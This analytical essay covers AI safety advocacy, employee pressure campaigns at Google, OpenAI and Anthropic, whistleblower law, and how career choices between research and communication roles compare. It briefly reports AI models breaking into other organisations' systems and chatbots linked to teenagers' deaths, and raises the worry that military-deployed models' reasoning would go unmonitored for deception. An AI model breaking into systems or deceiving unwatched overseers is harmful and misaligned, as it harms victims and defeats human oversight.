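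Safety groups could easily read too much into their good results. In a year with such a large swing to one party, many candidates were going to win anyway, and a group that supported them would have an excellent record without changing any result. Estimating the groups' effect would require comparing the races they spent money on with similar races they ignored. A group might also gain influence without changing any result, because politicians who saw the industry's groups lose may be less afraid of them next time.

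The campaign's topics also suggest that events did more than warnings to make AI a political issue. Voters could see their electricity bills, and parents had read about teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in internet searches. The extinction statement of 2023, the open letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley Park summit all got heavy news coverage, but hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until the stories about suicides appeared in August 2025.

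Advocates influenced what politicians could do about those deaths and the AI break-ins of 2026, although they didn't cause these events. Families and journalists made the harms public, and campaigners had spent years writing bills and getting to know legislators' staff. The campaigners' work may matter most in 2027, when a Congress that wants to do something about AI will need to decide what. But Congress could also spend its time on electricity prices and chatbots for children, and pass nothing that makes a catastrophe less likely.

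## Have employees changed what AI companies do?

Employees can put pressure on an AI company without waiting for Congress. They can sign petitions, talk to reporters, refuse work or leave. Roughly speaking, a company gives way when

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that staff will carry out a threat, L is what the company would lose if they did, and C is what it would lose by doing what they ask. Thousands of people who sign a letter and go back to work may worry managers less than one chief scientist who is ready to quit. If C is close to zero, or managers already wanted the change, they may agree without any real threat, and staff can get credit for something that would have happened anyway.

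### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

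The staff got most of what they wanted, but Google could afford to agree. The contract was then worth millions of dollars, while Google earned more than $100 billion a year and was competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere. In October it also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which looks like a much bigger sacrifice. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the new principles. Google gave that reason too, but it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it might not have won anyway.

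Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a defence software company, took over much of the work. The campaign therefore changed Google's behaviour much more than the Pentagon's.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. The employees had won a written policy, but managers could rewrite it whenever they thought staff would tolerate the change.

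### The revolt at OpenAI

The most powerful staff campaign so far brought back Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back in less than a week, most of the board left, and he still runs the company.

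Abrams and Williams (2023), in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, drew a lesson for managers about how quickly they can lose their employees' trust. The lesson for AI safety is more troubling, because the staff used their power to overrule the board, the only body that could dismiss Altman. The board hadn't said that its decision was about safety, but a future board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would face the same threat from its staff.

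Others wanted Altman back too. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, stepped in to protect its investment, while prominent investors and executives lobbied for him. Staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

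Some employees may have signed the letter out of fear. In the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one participant was reminded of a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia signed to keep their jobs. Once most of an office has signed something, the few who haven't are easy to notice. But the letter worked whatever their motives, because Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable by letting nearly everyone go together without losing a month's pay.

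### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Six months later, some of OpenAI's best-known safety staff left. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported his resignation alongside those of Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead, and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. OpenAI broke up Leike and Sutskever's team. The people who left were hard to replace, but once they had gone, the company had nothing to gain by giving them what they wanted.

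Daniel Kokotajlo, a less famous employee, got a quicker result. OpenAI, where he was a researcher, had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares.

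OpenAI doesn't appear to have brought the agreements back. It had good reasons to drop them, since they were embarrassing, would have put off recruits and might not have held up in court. Kokotajlo's refusal and a journalist's reporting made it awkward to keep a policy that was worth little to the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them was William Saunders, who two years earlier had described his working week at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

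No frontier company adopted the whole list. California's SB 53 later required large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but State Senator Scott Wiener had proposed whistleblower protections before the letter appeared. The letter probably helped him argue that they were necessary.

### Turner's campaign against a Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, one of the researchers interviewed in *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, later worked at Google DeepMind. His account of leaving is useful because people seldom describe a failed campaign in this much detail. After federal immigration officers killed two people in January 2026, he began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In February, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the limits in its contract on autonomous weapons and surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models.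 Turner then tried to stop Google from accepting the same terms.

Turner wanted the largest possible L in the formula from the smallest possible group. He didn't expect Google to care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. Managers could also break up a large group, for instance by offering its senior members $15 million each to stay, after which nobody could be sure the others would still leave. He thought he might need only one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

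He started by building support for Dean. He posted in an internal discussion channel, noted who had reacted with a heart, and approached those people privately. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues had signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March Turner signed a court brief in which AI professionals backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. He recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind, and Dean signed too.

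The brief may have been the most effective part of the campaign. The New York Times reported that it added to some officials' worries that Google, which had already backed out of Project Maven, was risky to rely on because it might back out again. The 2018 protest therefore still had some effect eight years later, even though Google had dropped the policy that resulted from the protest.

Turner also spent his own time, including holiday, writing a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to demand. It included contract terms and a seven-person review body appointed by the chief scientist. Managers could have overruled this body, but all of Google's AI staff would have learned of it from an annual report. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud division two seats and limited any delay to ten days.

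Dean had lunch with Turner but didn't take up the suggestion to lead the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him on to their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign such a deal.

Google signed its contract with the Pentagon in late April. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that only hours earlier, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. According to Turner, the contract lists what the Pentagon "should not" do with the models, but these limits aren't binding and are weaker than those in OpenAI's contract. He left soon afterwards and knew of only one other person who resigned over the deal.

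Turner thinks Dean could have stopped it by threatening to quit, and that the contract would contain at least some binding limits if Dean had made that threat. This is a weak inference, because a failed threat would have left the same contract. Turner doesn't disclose what Dean told him at lunch, and he warns that readers can't check some of his descriptions.

Google also had much more to lose than in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google also faced federal antitrust cases. Even losing its chief scientist might have seemed less damaging than a fight with the government.

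Dean did leave in August, with three colleagues, to found a company. According to the updated version of Turner's essay, Dean said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places the departures amid wider trouble at Google DeepMind, where Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on the same day. Turner is glad that Dean has honoured his pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure to the contract.

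The contract also matters to people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. Turner expects Google's models to run on isolated military computers, where by default nobody with the right training would read the models' written reasoning for signs of deception.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can turn down such terms. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated later efforts to make peace with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's leaders had chosen the limits themselves and went to court over the Pentagon's response, so staff were mostly pushing them to keep a position they already held.

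### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading companies made a milder appeal, with their bosses' support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. It argues that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. It therefore asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

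Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that the AI employees' letter only asks the government to make slowing down possible later. This helps explain why it attracted people with quite different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race", while another signatory compared AI to electricity and wanted it introduced thoughtfully.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. The request was addressed to the government and some company leaders had signed it, so it is odd to describe the statement as employees putting pressure on their companies.

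Two proposals followed. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's report on the plan, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

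Their suggested measure came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July statement. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln q)

q is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower numbers are better. A limit would presumably bar companies from going below a set perplexity until they showed that their safeguards were good enough.

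On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signatory, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models far better at practical tasks, which would push the whole industry toward that approach.

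The statement and these proposals are clearly linked, since Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the statement and worked on the proposals. John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT and is now at another company, had written beside his signature that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

It is much harder to show that the statement changed the companies' minds. Anthropic had already said in June that it favoured the ability to slow or pause advanced AI. Between July and November, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and voters elected a Congress more interested in regulating AI. These events gave managers their own reasons to propose limits.

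The statement may also have helped by creating "common knowledge", as Schulman thought it would. People at each company would know that their rivals had the same worry and knew that others shared it. An executive who fears looking weak can propose limits more easily after seeing a rival's chief scientist ask for something similar. But neither proposal binds anyone, and it is too early to tell whether the companies will agree on a measure.

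### Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman and his wife, Anna, are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI. A super PAC is an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had said the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. In February, the group told The New York Times to expect the second payment by the end of March.

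That payment never arrived. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 lists $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans on 12 September. The group's filing for January to March 2026 shows contributions only from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $25 million.

The couple do not appear to have given again after their $25 million payment of September 2025. In early December 2026 the donation tracker Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* listed no later gift from them. It put the group's fundraising at $75.1 million, which equals the $50.1 million and $25 million of contributions in the two official filings, so the total includes no other large donation. News coverage in October had given the impression of a new gift. On 22 October a Taiwanese financial news site, 鉅亨網, relayed a Reuters report of a $25 million donation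 in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, but the article was describing the September 2025 payment, and it also mentions that the couple had withdrawn a second pledge.

Brockman separately gave $25 million to a different group, Donald Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

Some reports credit employees with stopping the second payment to Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the politics inside OpenAI. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group that favours regulation, also said that pressure from inside and outside the company caused the reversal, though it has an interest in presenting the reversal as a win for its side.

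Brockman's own explanation is milder. In June he told staff he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He had no plans to give more "at this time". In a May interview he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

These accounts overlap, because employees who complain about a donation are part of the distraction. Staff discontent probably contributed to Brockman's decision, but "forced" is too strong, because he had other reasons and left himself free to donate later. The payment was already overdue by April, so he may have had doubts for some time before he wrote to staff. The more than $200,000 that some OpenAI employees pooled for the Guardrails Alliance can't have caused his decision, because they announced it in July, after his message.

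The decision did little to weaken Leading the Future, which had received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz. A change in OpenAI's lobbying could matter more. Curi reports that employees claimed to have helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove these decisions. Some people close to the AI companies told Curi instead that regulation had come to look inevitable and executives wanted to shape it.

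### A resignation and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Curi calls their endorsement a "remarkable show of internal solidarity".

A person who resigns gives up most of their power over the company. The colleagues who stayed may have more influence, because managers have to keep working with them and could lose them too. But Curi mentions no resulting change in Anthropic's practices. The episode is better evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticise it openly than that their criticism changes what the company does.

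OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi saw the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. Her article doesn't include a response from the employees, or details of what the information was and who received it.

Both interpretations could be right. A company that holds dangerous models and knows about unpatched security flaws has to be able to dismiss people who leak, but it could use the same rule to get rid of critics. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know whether the information revealed a danger, whether the employees had tried to report it internally, and whether OpenAI also punishes leaks that make it look good. Without these facts, the case is poor evidence of retaliation. It may still make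 other employees more cautious, because they don't know exactly which disclosures could get them fired.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

An employee who reports a danger may have some legal protection, depending on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

In California, home to most of the frontier companies, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe either that the company has broken this law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

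These employees can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the company's response.

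SB 53 may not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, and it doesn't cover someone who takes a story to a newspaper. It would probably have done little for Turner, who objected to a contract that was legal. Older Californian laws help with some of these cases. One protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager. Another stops employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their staff's political activities, which helps someone at OpenAI who donates to a group that the company's president opposes.

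American federal law has no general protection for people who report dangerous AI. Securities law bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the financial regulator, and employees of publicly traded companies have extra protection if they report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees would gain that extra protection if their companies went public. These protections don't cover every report of dangerous AI, because a model can be dangerous even if no one has misled investors.

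The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former workers, including contractors, who told federal authorities, Congress or their managers about serious dangers to public safety or about security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model. A worker whose employer retaliated could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The act is still only a bill, and supporters would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

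The European Union's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further in one respect. People normally have to report to the company or an authority first, but the rules can also protect someone who goes public if nobody acts on the report or the danger is imminent. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the last request in the *Right to Warn* letter, though it is of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco.

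### When pressure works

The cases look quite different when set side by side:

| Case | Staff's leverage | What the company or its leaders did | Did it last? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Resignations and bad publicity | Let the contract end and banned weapons work | Until 2025 | The contract was small |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Nearly everyone could move to Microsoft | Reinstated Altman | Yes | Microsoft and investors wanted him back |
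| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Embarrassment | Dropped them | Apparently | They might not have held up in court |
| *Right to Warn*, 2024 | Inside knowledge | Little, until the law required some of it | The law is still in force | Lawmakers were already interested |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Dean's possible departure | Signed it | – | The government could punish a refusal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Expertise and support from leaders | Proposed limits | Too early to tell | Leaders already agreed; break-ins and elections |
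| Brockman's second donation, 2026 | Discontent among valuable staff | He withheld it | So far | He disagreed with some of the group's spending |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Publicity and colleagues' support | No known change | – | – |

Staff have had most success when they asked for something the company could easily give up. OpenAI could drop its exit agreements and lose almost nothing, and Google hardly needed the money from Maven. The main exception is the revolt of 2023, when employees had a rich company ready to hire all of them and powerful allies who wanted the same result. No campaign for more caution has had comparable advantages. Safety campaigners would come closest if a large share of a company's best researchers agreed in advance to leave over the same specific decision and had somewhere else to go.

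Very few people have this kind of power. Curi reports that pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people. Even Turner, who was a research scientist at a leading company, thought he could win only through Dean.

A concession also lasts longer when managers can't undo it alone. Google could delete its principles because it had written them itself, but a Californian company can't repeal SB 53. Even Turner's review body would have made it more awkward for managers to overrule staff quietly. Employees who have won a promise would do well to ask for it to be written into a contract, or to support a law that requires it.

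These eight cases aren't a fair sample of what happens when employees object, because a company changing course after a petition makes a good news story and engineers who complain to a manager without success usually tell nobody. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff run 100 campaigns and win 10. If reporters cover 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, the public hears about 17 campaigns, and nearly half of those succeeded even though the real success rate was one in ten.

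Some successes stay hidden too. A manager who drops a bad idea after a respected researcher objects privately has no reason to announce it, and fear of losing staff may prevent some decisions before anyone needs to complain. But this hidden influence is likely to be strongest on small matters, where companies give up little by agreeing. The public record contains no clear case since 2018 in which employees made a company accept a large and lasting loss for the sake of safety on contracts or the pace of development, where the companies have the most money and power at stake.

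## How the roles compare for one more person

Someone choosing between these roles needs to know who would do each job if they didn't. Some clues come from the job market, where research training has far more applicants than places, while employers struggle to fill some other posts.

### Competition for research places

At MATS, a training programme formerly called SERI MATS, fellows spend about three months on a research project with an experienced mentor. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) that the success rate for applications fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. It rose to 5.7% in summer 2026, for which MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applications and 126 offers.

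SPAR, a larger mentoring programme, also received far more applications: 6,000 for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), which runs the programme, expected to accept well over 500 people from that round. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of good ones rose too.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people can apply to several programmes. If five programmes each accepted 6% of applicants and decided independently, someone who applied to all five would have this chance of at least one offer:

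1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27%

AI safety programmes look for similar strengths, so some people get several offers while many get none. Organisers still reject applicants who would have been a good fit if there had been room, whom *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) calls "near misses". If the best rejected applicant is nearly as good as the last one accepted, a newcomer who gets a place adds little.

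Places are scarce largely because supervisors are scarce. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of guidance drops. Organisations therefore prefer people who need hardly any supervision. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight organisations in June and found that only 6% were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. It covers few employers and doesn't separate research from other work, but its findings fit what the interviewees described.

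A recent graduate and an experienced researcher who can run a team both count as "one more researcher", but the experienced researcher could create places for some of the thousands of people the graduate is competing with.

### Far fewer people train for other roles

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with roughly 300 places in total. They also reported that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who met the main requirements.

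*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field, about half the research figure. Some people take two or three fellowships in a row, so the number of individuals is smaller. Still, many fellows won't find a research job in AI safety unless the field grows very quickly.

Kairos and Constellation's estimate is weaker evidence about communicators. Their main concern was a shortage of "generalists", a label that covers programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, founders and chiefs of staff as well as people who work in communications. The field could be short of people who can manage a research programme but have enough who can make videos. Of the seven programmes, one trained journalists and another trained communicators. The rest prepared people to work in policy, start organisations or run university groups, and none of the seven was for distillers.

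The gap may also be closing. Kairos reports that training organisations have redirected a lot of effort towards generalists since April, and it has raised $50 million to expand its own work over two years. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first group in a residency that Kairos and Constellation set up. Those 27 residents are a large addition, since the organisers had estimated that earlier programmes led to only five to ten field-building hires a year. MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders, according to its *Autumn 2026*.

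It is hard to tell how much any of this training adds. Kairos has traced about 80 people from its programmes into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, but some of them would have got those jobs anyway. An audit of 17 talent programmes found that none had published outcomes for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants.

### What leaders of the field say it lacks

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports Kidd's account of which jobs are hard to fill, with research managers first. They need to know something about safety research and be good with people, but most people who care about AI safety would rather do the research than manage it. Kidd also wants more mid-career people and executives, especially executives who have managed and expanded a team of more than 30. Communicators appear in the same entry as founders and field-builders, but the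 explanation there covers only room and money for new organisations.

Several of the people who report these shortages run programmes that train people to fill them. Kairos and Constellation published their estimate while recruiting for their generalist residency. Kidd declares a conflict of interest in *AI safety undervalues founders*, and 80,000 Hours mentions that new organisations supply vacancies for its job board. They may well be right, since they see more applications than almost anyone else. But they are also likely to notice shortages that more training could fix and give less attention to other causes.

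A survey from February 2026 covered people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of leaders in work on catastrophic risks. The 58 respondents each chose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy came first. Policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States also ranked highly. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this result in its case for advocacy.

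Asking where more resources should go, rather than which field matters most, is a fairly good way to compare roles. Someone could think research is the most important work and still choose advocacy because it gets so few resources. In a report commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens relied on quick estimates that put funding for policy advocacy and similar work at less than 10% of funding for research.

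The respondents were a selected group, however. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and noted that organisers had given them essays arguing for particular priorities. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Another critic objected to calling so many guests leaders. The survey also asked about resources, which could mean money for existing advocates instead of jobs for new ones, although the guests who wrote essays mostly agreed that the field lacked talent more than money.

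### Experienced people who can't find a post

Some people with the skills that people in the field say they want have trouble getting in. In a discussion of Kairos and Constellation's estimate, a communications executive with more than 20 years' experience described taking several courses, going to events and asking for referrals without finding a way into the field. They were often the oldest person at those events and the only one without a research or technical background. Several others on the same course had similar trouble. One of the people behind the estimate replied that organisations do advertise most of these jobs, but that most applicants don't meet the requirements.

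Both accounts could be accurate. Researchers on another project interviewed people at eight AI safety organisations about hiring for operations and management. Most hired mainly through personal connections, and some managers found it hard to judge a background in consulting, government or industry. A small research organisation had no shortage because it had found the person it needed through a referral. Several interviewees thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. Someone who had run a national AI safety group doubted this would happen without a lot of individual mentoring.

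Researchers may have an advantage when they apply for non-research jobs. In a 2025 discussion of careers, an experienced hiring manager said he would choose a former safety researcher over a business graduate to manage people, because he could teach the researcher to manage but couldn't teach the graduate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A former civil servant who taught mathematics agreed.

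Part of the shortage may therefore come from how employers choose people. If they overlook good communicators whose careers look unfamiliar, better hiring would help more than adding another such communicator, which wouldn't help much.

### Why a hard-to-fill post may not be the most valuable

A long-standing vacancy is good evidence that whoever fills it would be hard to replace, but poor evidence of how much the work matters. A hospital might spend two years looking for a night receptionist who speaks five languages, while every post for a surgeon attracts 50 applicants, and still care far more about its surgeons.

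Posts may stay empty because the pay is low. Kairos advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, with more for people in expensive cities, which is far less than a frontier company may pay an engineer. The employer may also want a combination of skills that hardly anyone has, or prefer an empty post to a bad hire. Someone who hears that a job attracts only five qualified applicants still has to find out whether they would be one of them or one of the hundreds who apply without being qualified.

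Kairos and Constellation argue that generalists are harder to find than researchers and that this limits what the field can do with its money and ideas. They deliberately make no strong claim that generalists have more impact.

### A worked comparison

Two numbers matter for each job: how much better the person would do it than the next candidate, and how much the work is worth. An invented example shows how they combine. Priya could take a research post or a communication post, and would produce 100 units of work a year in either. If the next candidate would do a fraction q as well, Priya adds

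100 × (1 − q)

Suppose that the next candidate for the research post would do 95% as well, because so many good people applied. Priya would add 5 units of research. The next candidate for the communication post would do only 60% as well, so there she would add 40 units. If one unit of communication is worth v units of research, communication wins when

40v > 5, or v > 1/8

Priya could believe that a year of her research is worth four times as much as a year of her communication and still do more good as a communicator. As a communicator she would add 40 units of communication, which are worth 10 units of research, while as a researcher she would add only 5 units of research.

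The answer changes if Priya is an exceptional researcher and the next candidate would do only half as well. She would then add 50 units of research or 40 of communication, so communication would be the better choice only if a unit of it were worth more than 1.25 units of research. People can therefore believe that the field lacks communicators more than researchers and still advise its best researchers to stay in research. Kairos and Constellation similarly expect smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%.

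Small errors in comparing candidates matter a great deal when the candidates are close. If the next researcher would do 90% as well as Priya instead of 95%, her contribution to research doubles to 10 units, and her contribution to communication would have to be twice as large to beat it. No employer can reliably tell 90% from 95% from an application and two interviews. Priya might learn more by trying each kind of work for a few months and asking people with experience of both how she compares.

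The same approach works for machine-learning engineers if the units measure safety rather than code, since the next candidate might write equally good code but skip the safety tests. MATS found that frontier companies mainly have existing staff build safety methods into products, because the work takes senior engineering skill and knowledge of the company's systems. An engineer who already has such a job may be harder to replace than an outsider who wants to enter safety research.

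A distiller rarely takes a job that someone else would have filled, because there are hardly any posts for distillers. A good distiller may therefore add all 100 units, but first has to find a funder or researcher willing to pay for the work.

A participant in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that an ordinary employee should be compared with a reasonably good replacement, whereas for a founder the question is whether the organisation would exist without them. Another participant was more cautious about work that multiplies its effect through other people. They had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at workshops, and their most obvious effect on anyone was that one attendee later left another job to do capabilities work at OpenAI.

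### What the displaced candidate does instead

So far the example assumes that anyone Priya displaces does nothing further for AI safety. But if the researcher she displaces fills a post that would have stayed empty, her decision adds the full 100 units, as with Maya and Tom, the two candidates for a frontier-company job. The same is true if a displaced communicator fills a communication post that would have stayed empty.

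| How well the next candidates would do | What the displaced person does | Research added | Communication added | Communication wins if a unit is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in research, 60% in communication | Leaves the field | 5 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 90% in research, 60% in communication | Leaves the field | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 50% in research, 60% in communication | Leaves the field | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
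| 95% in research, 60% in communication | A researcher fills an empty post, a communicator leaves | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 95% in research, 60% in communication | A researcher leaves, a communicator fills an empty post | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |

More often, a displaced candidate takes a place from someone else. Suppose there are three research posts, and four people who would do 100, 95, 90 and 85 units of work in any of them. Without Priya, who would do 100, the other three fill the posts and do 270 units. With her, the person who would have done 85 gets no post, and the total is 285. Priya adds 15 units, although she would do only 5 more than the next-best person. In a longer chain of displacements, her contribution is the difference between her output and that of the last person displaced.

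The evidence on supervisors suggests that few posts for beginners stay empty for lack of applicants, so a displaced beginner will usually displace somebody else or leave the field. A displaced senior researcher can probably join another organisation that has been looking for one. Communication posts with very few qualified applicants may also stay empty, which would favour communication for a qualified beginner.

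The displaced candidate might also join a frontier company to do capabilities work. Priya could then do more harm than good by taking a research post from someone almost as good. A talented machine-learning researcher is more likely to move into capabilities work than a press officer is.

### Counting everything in research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, tried to compare training programmes using a single unit, the "quality-adjusted research year". This is a year of full-time work by an average research scientist at the peak of their career. The work is done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

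For each person in a programme, the model estimates

research years = type of researcher × ability × total over the career of (time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI)

It then subtracts what the person would have done without the programme. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. It discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, because a few people who start early can shape a whole subject. At that rate, research done in ten years is worth about 11% as much as research done today.

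The simplest example ignores most of these adjustments. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years on a relevant topic. Otherwise they would have worked on something irrelevant. The benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years

or 58 for every $1 million. With all the adjustments, the Center got these results for four student programmes and for paying researchers directly:

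| Programme | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | 170 |
| A student group at a leading university | 140 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | 35 |
| The Center's own summer course | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | 4.7 |

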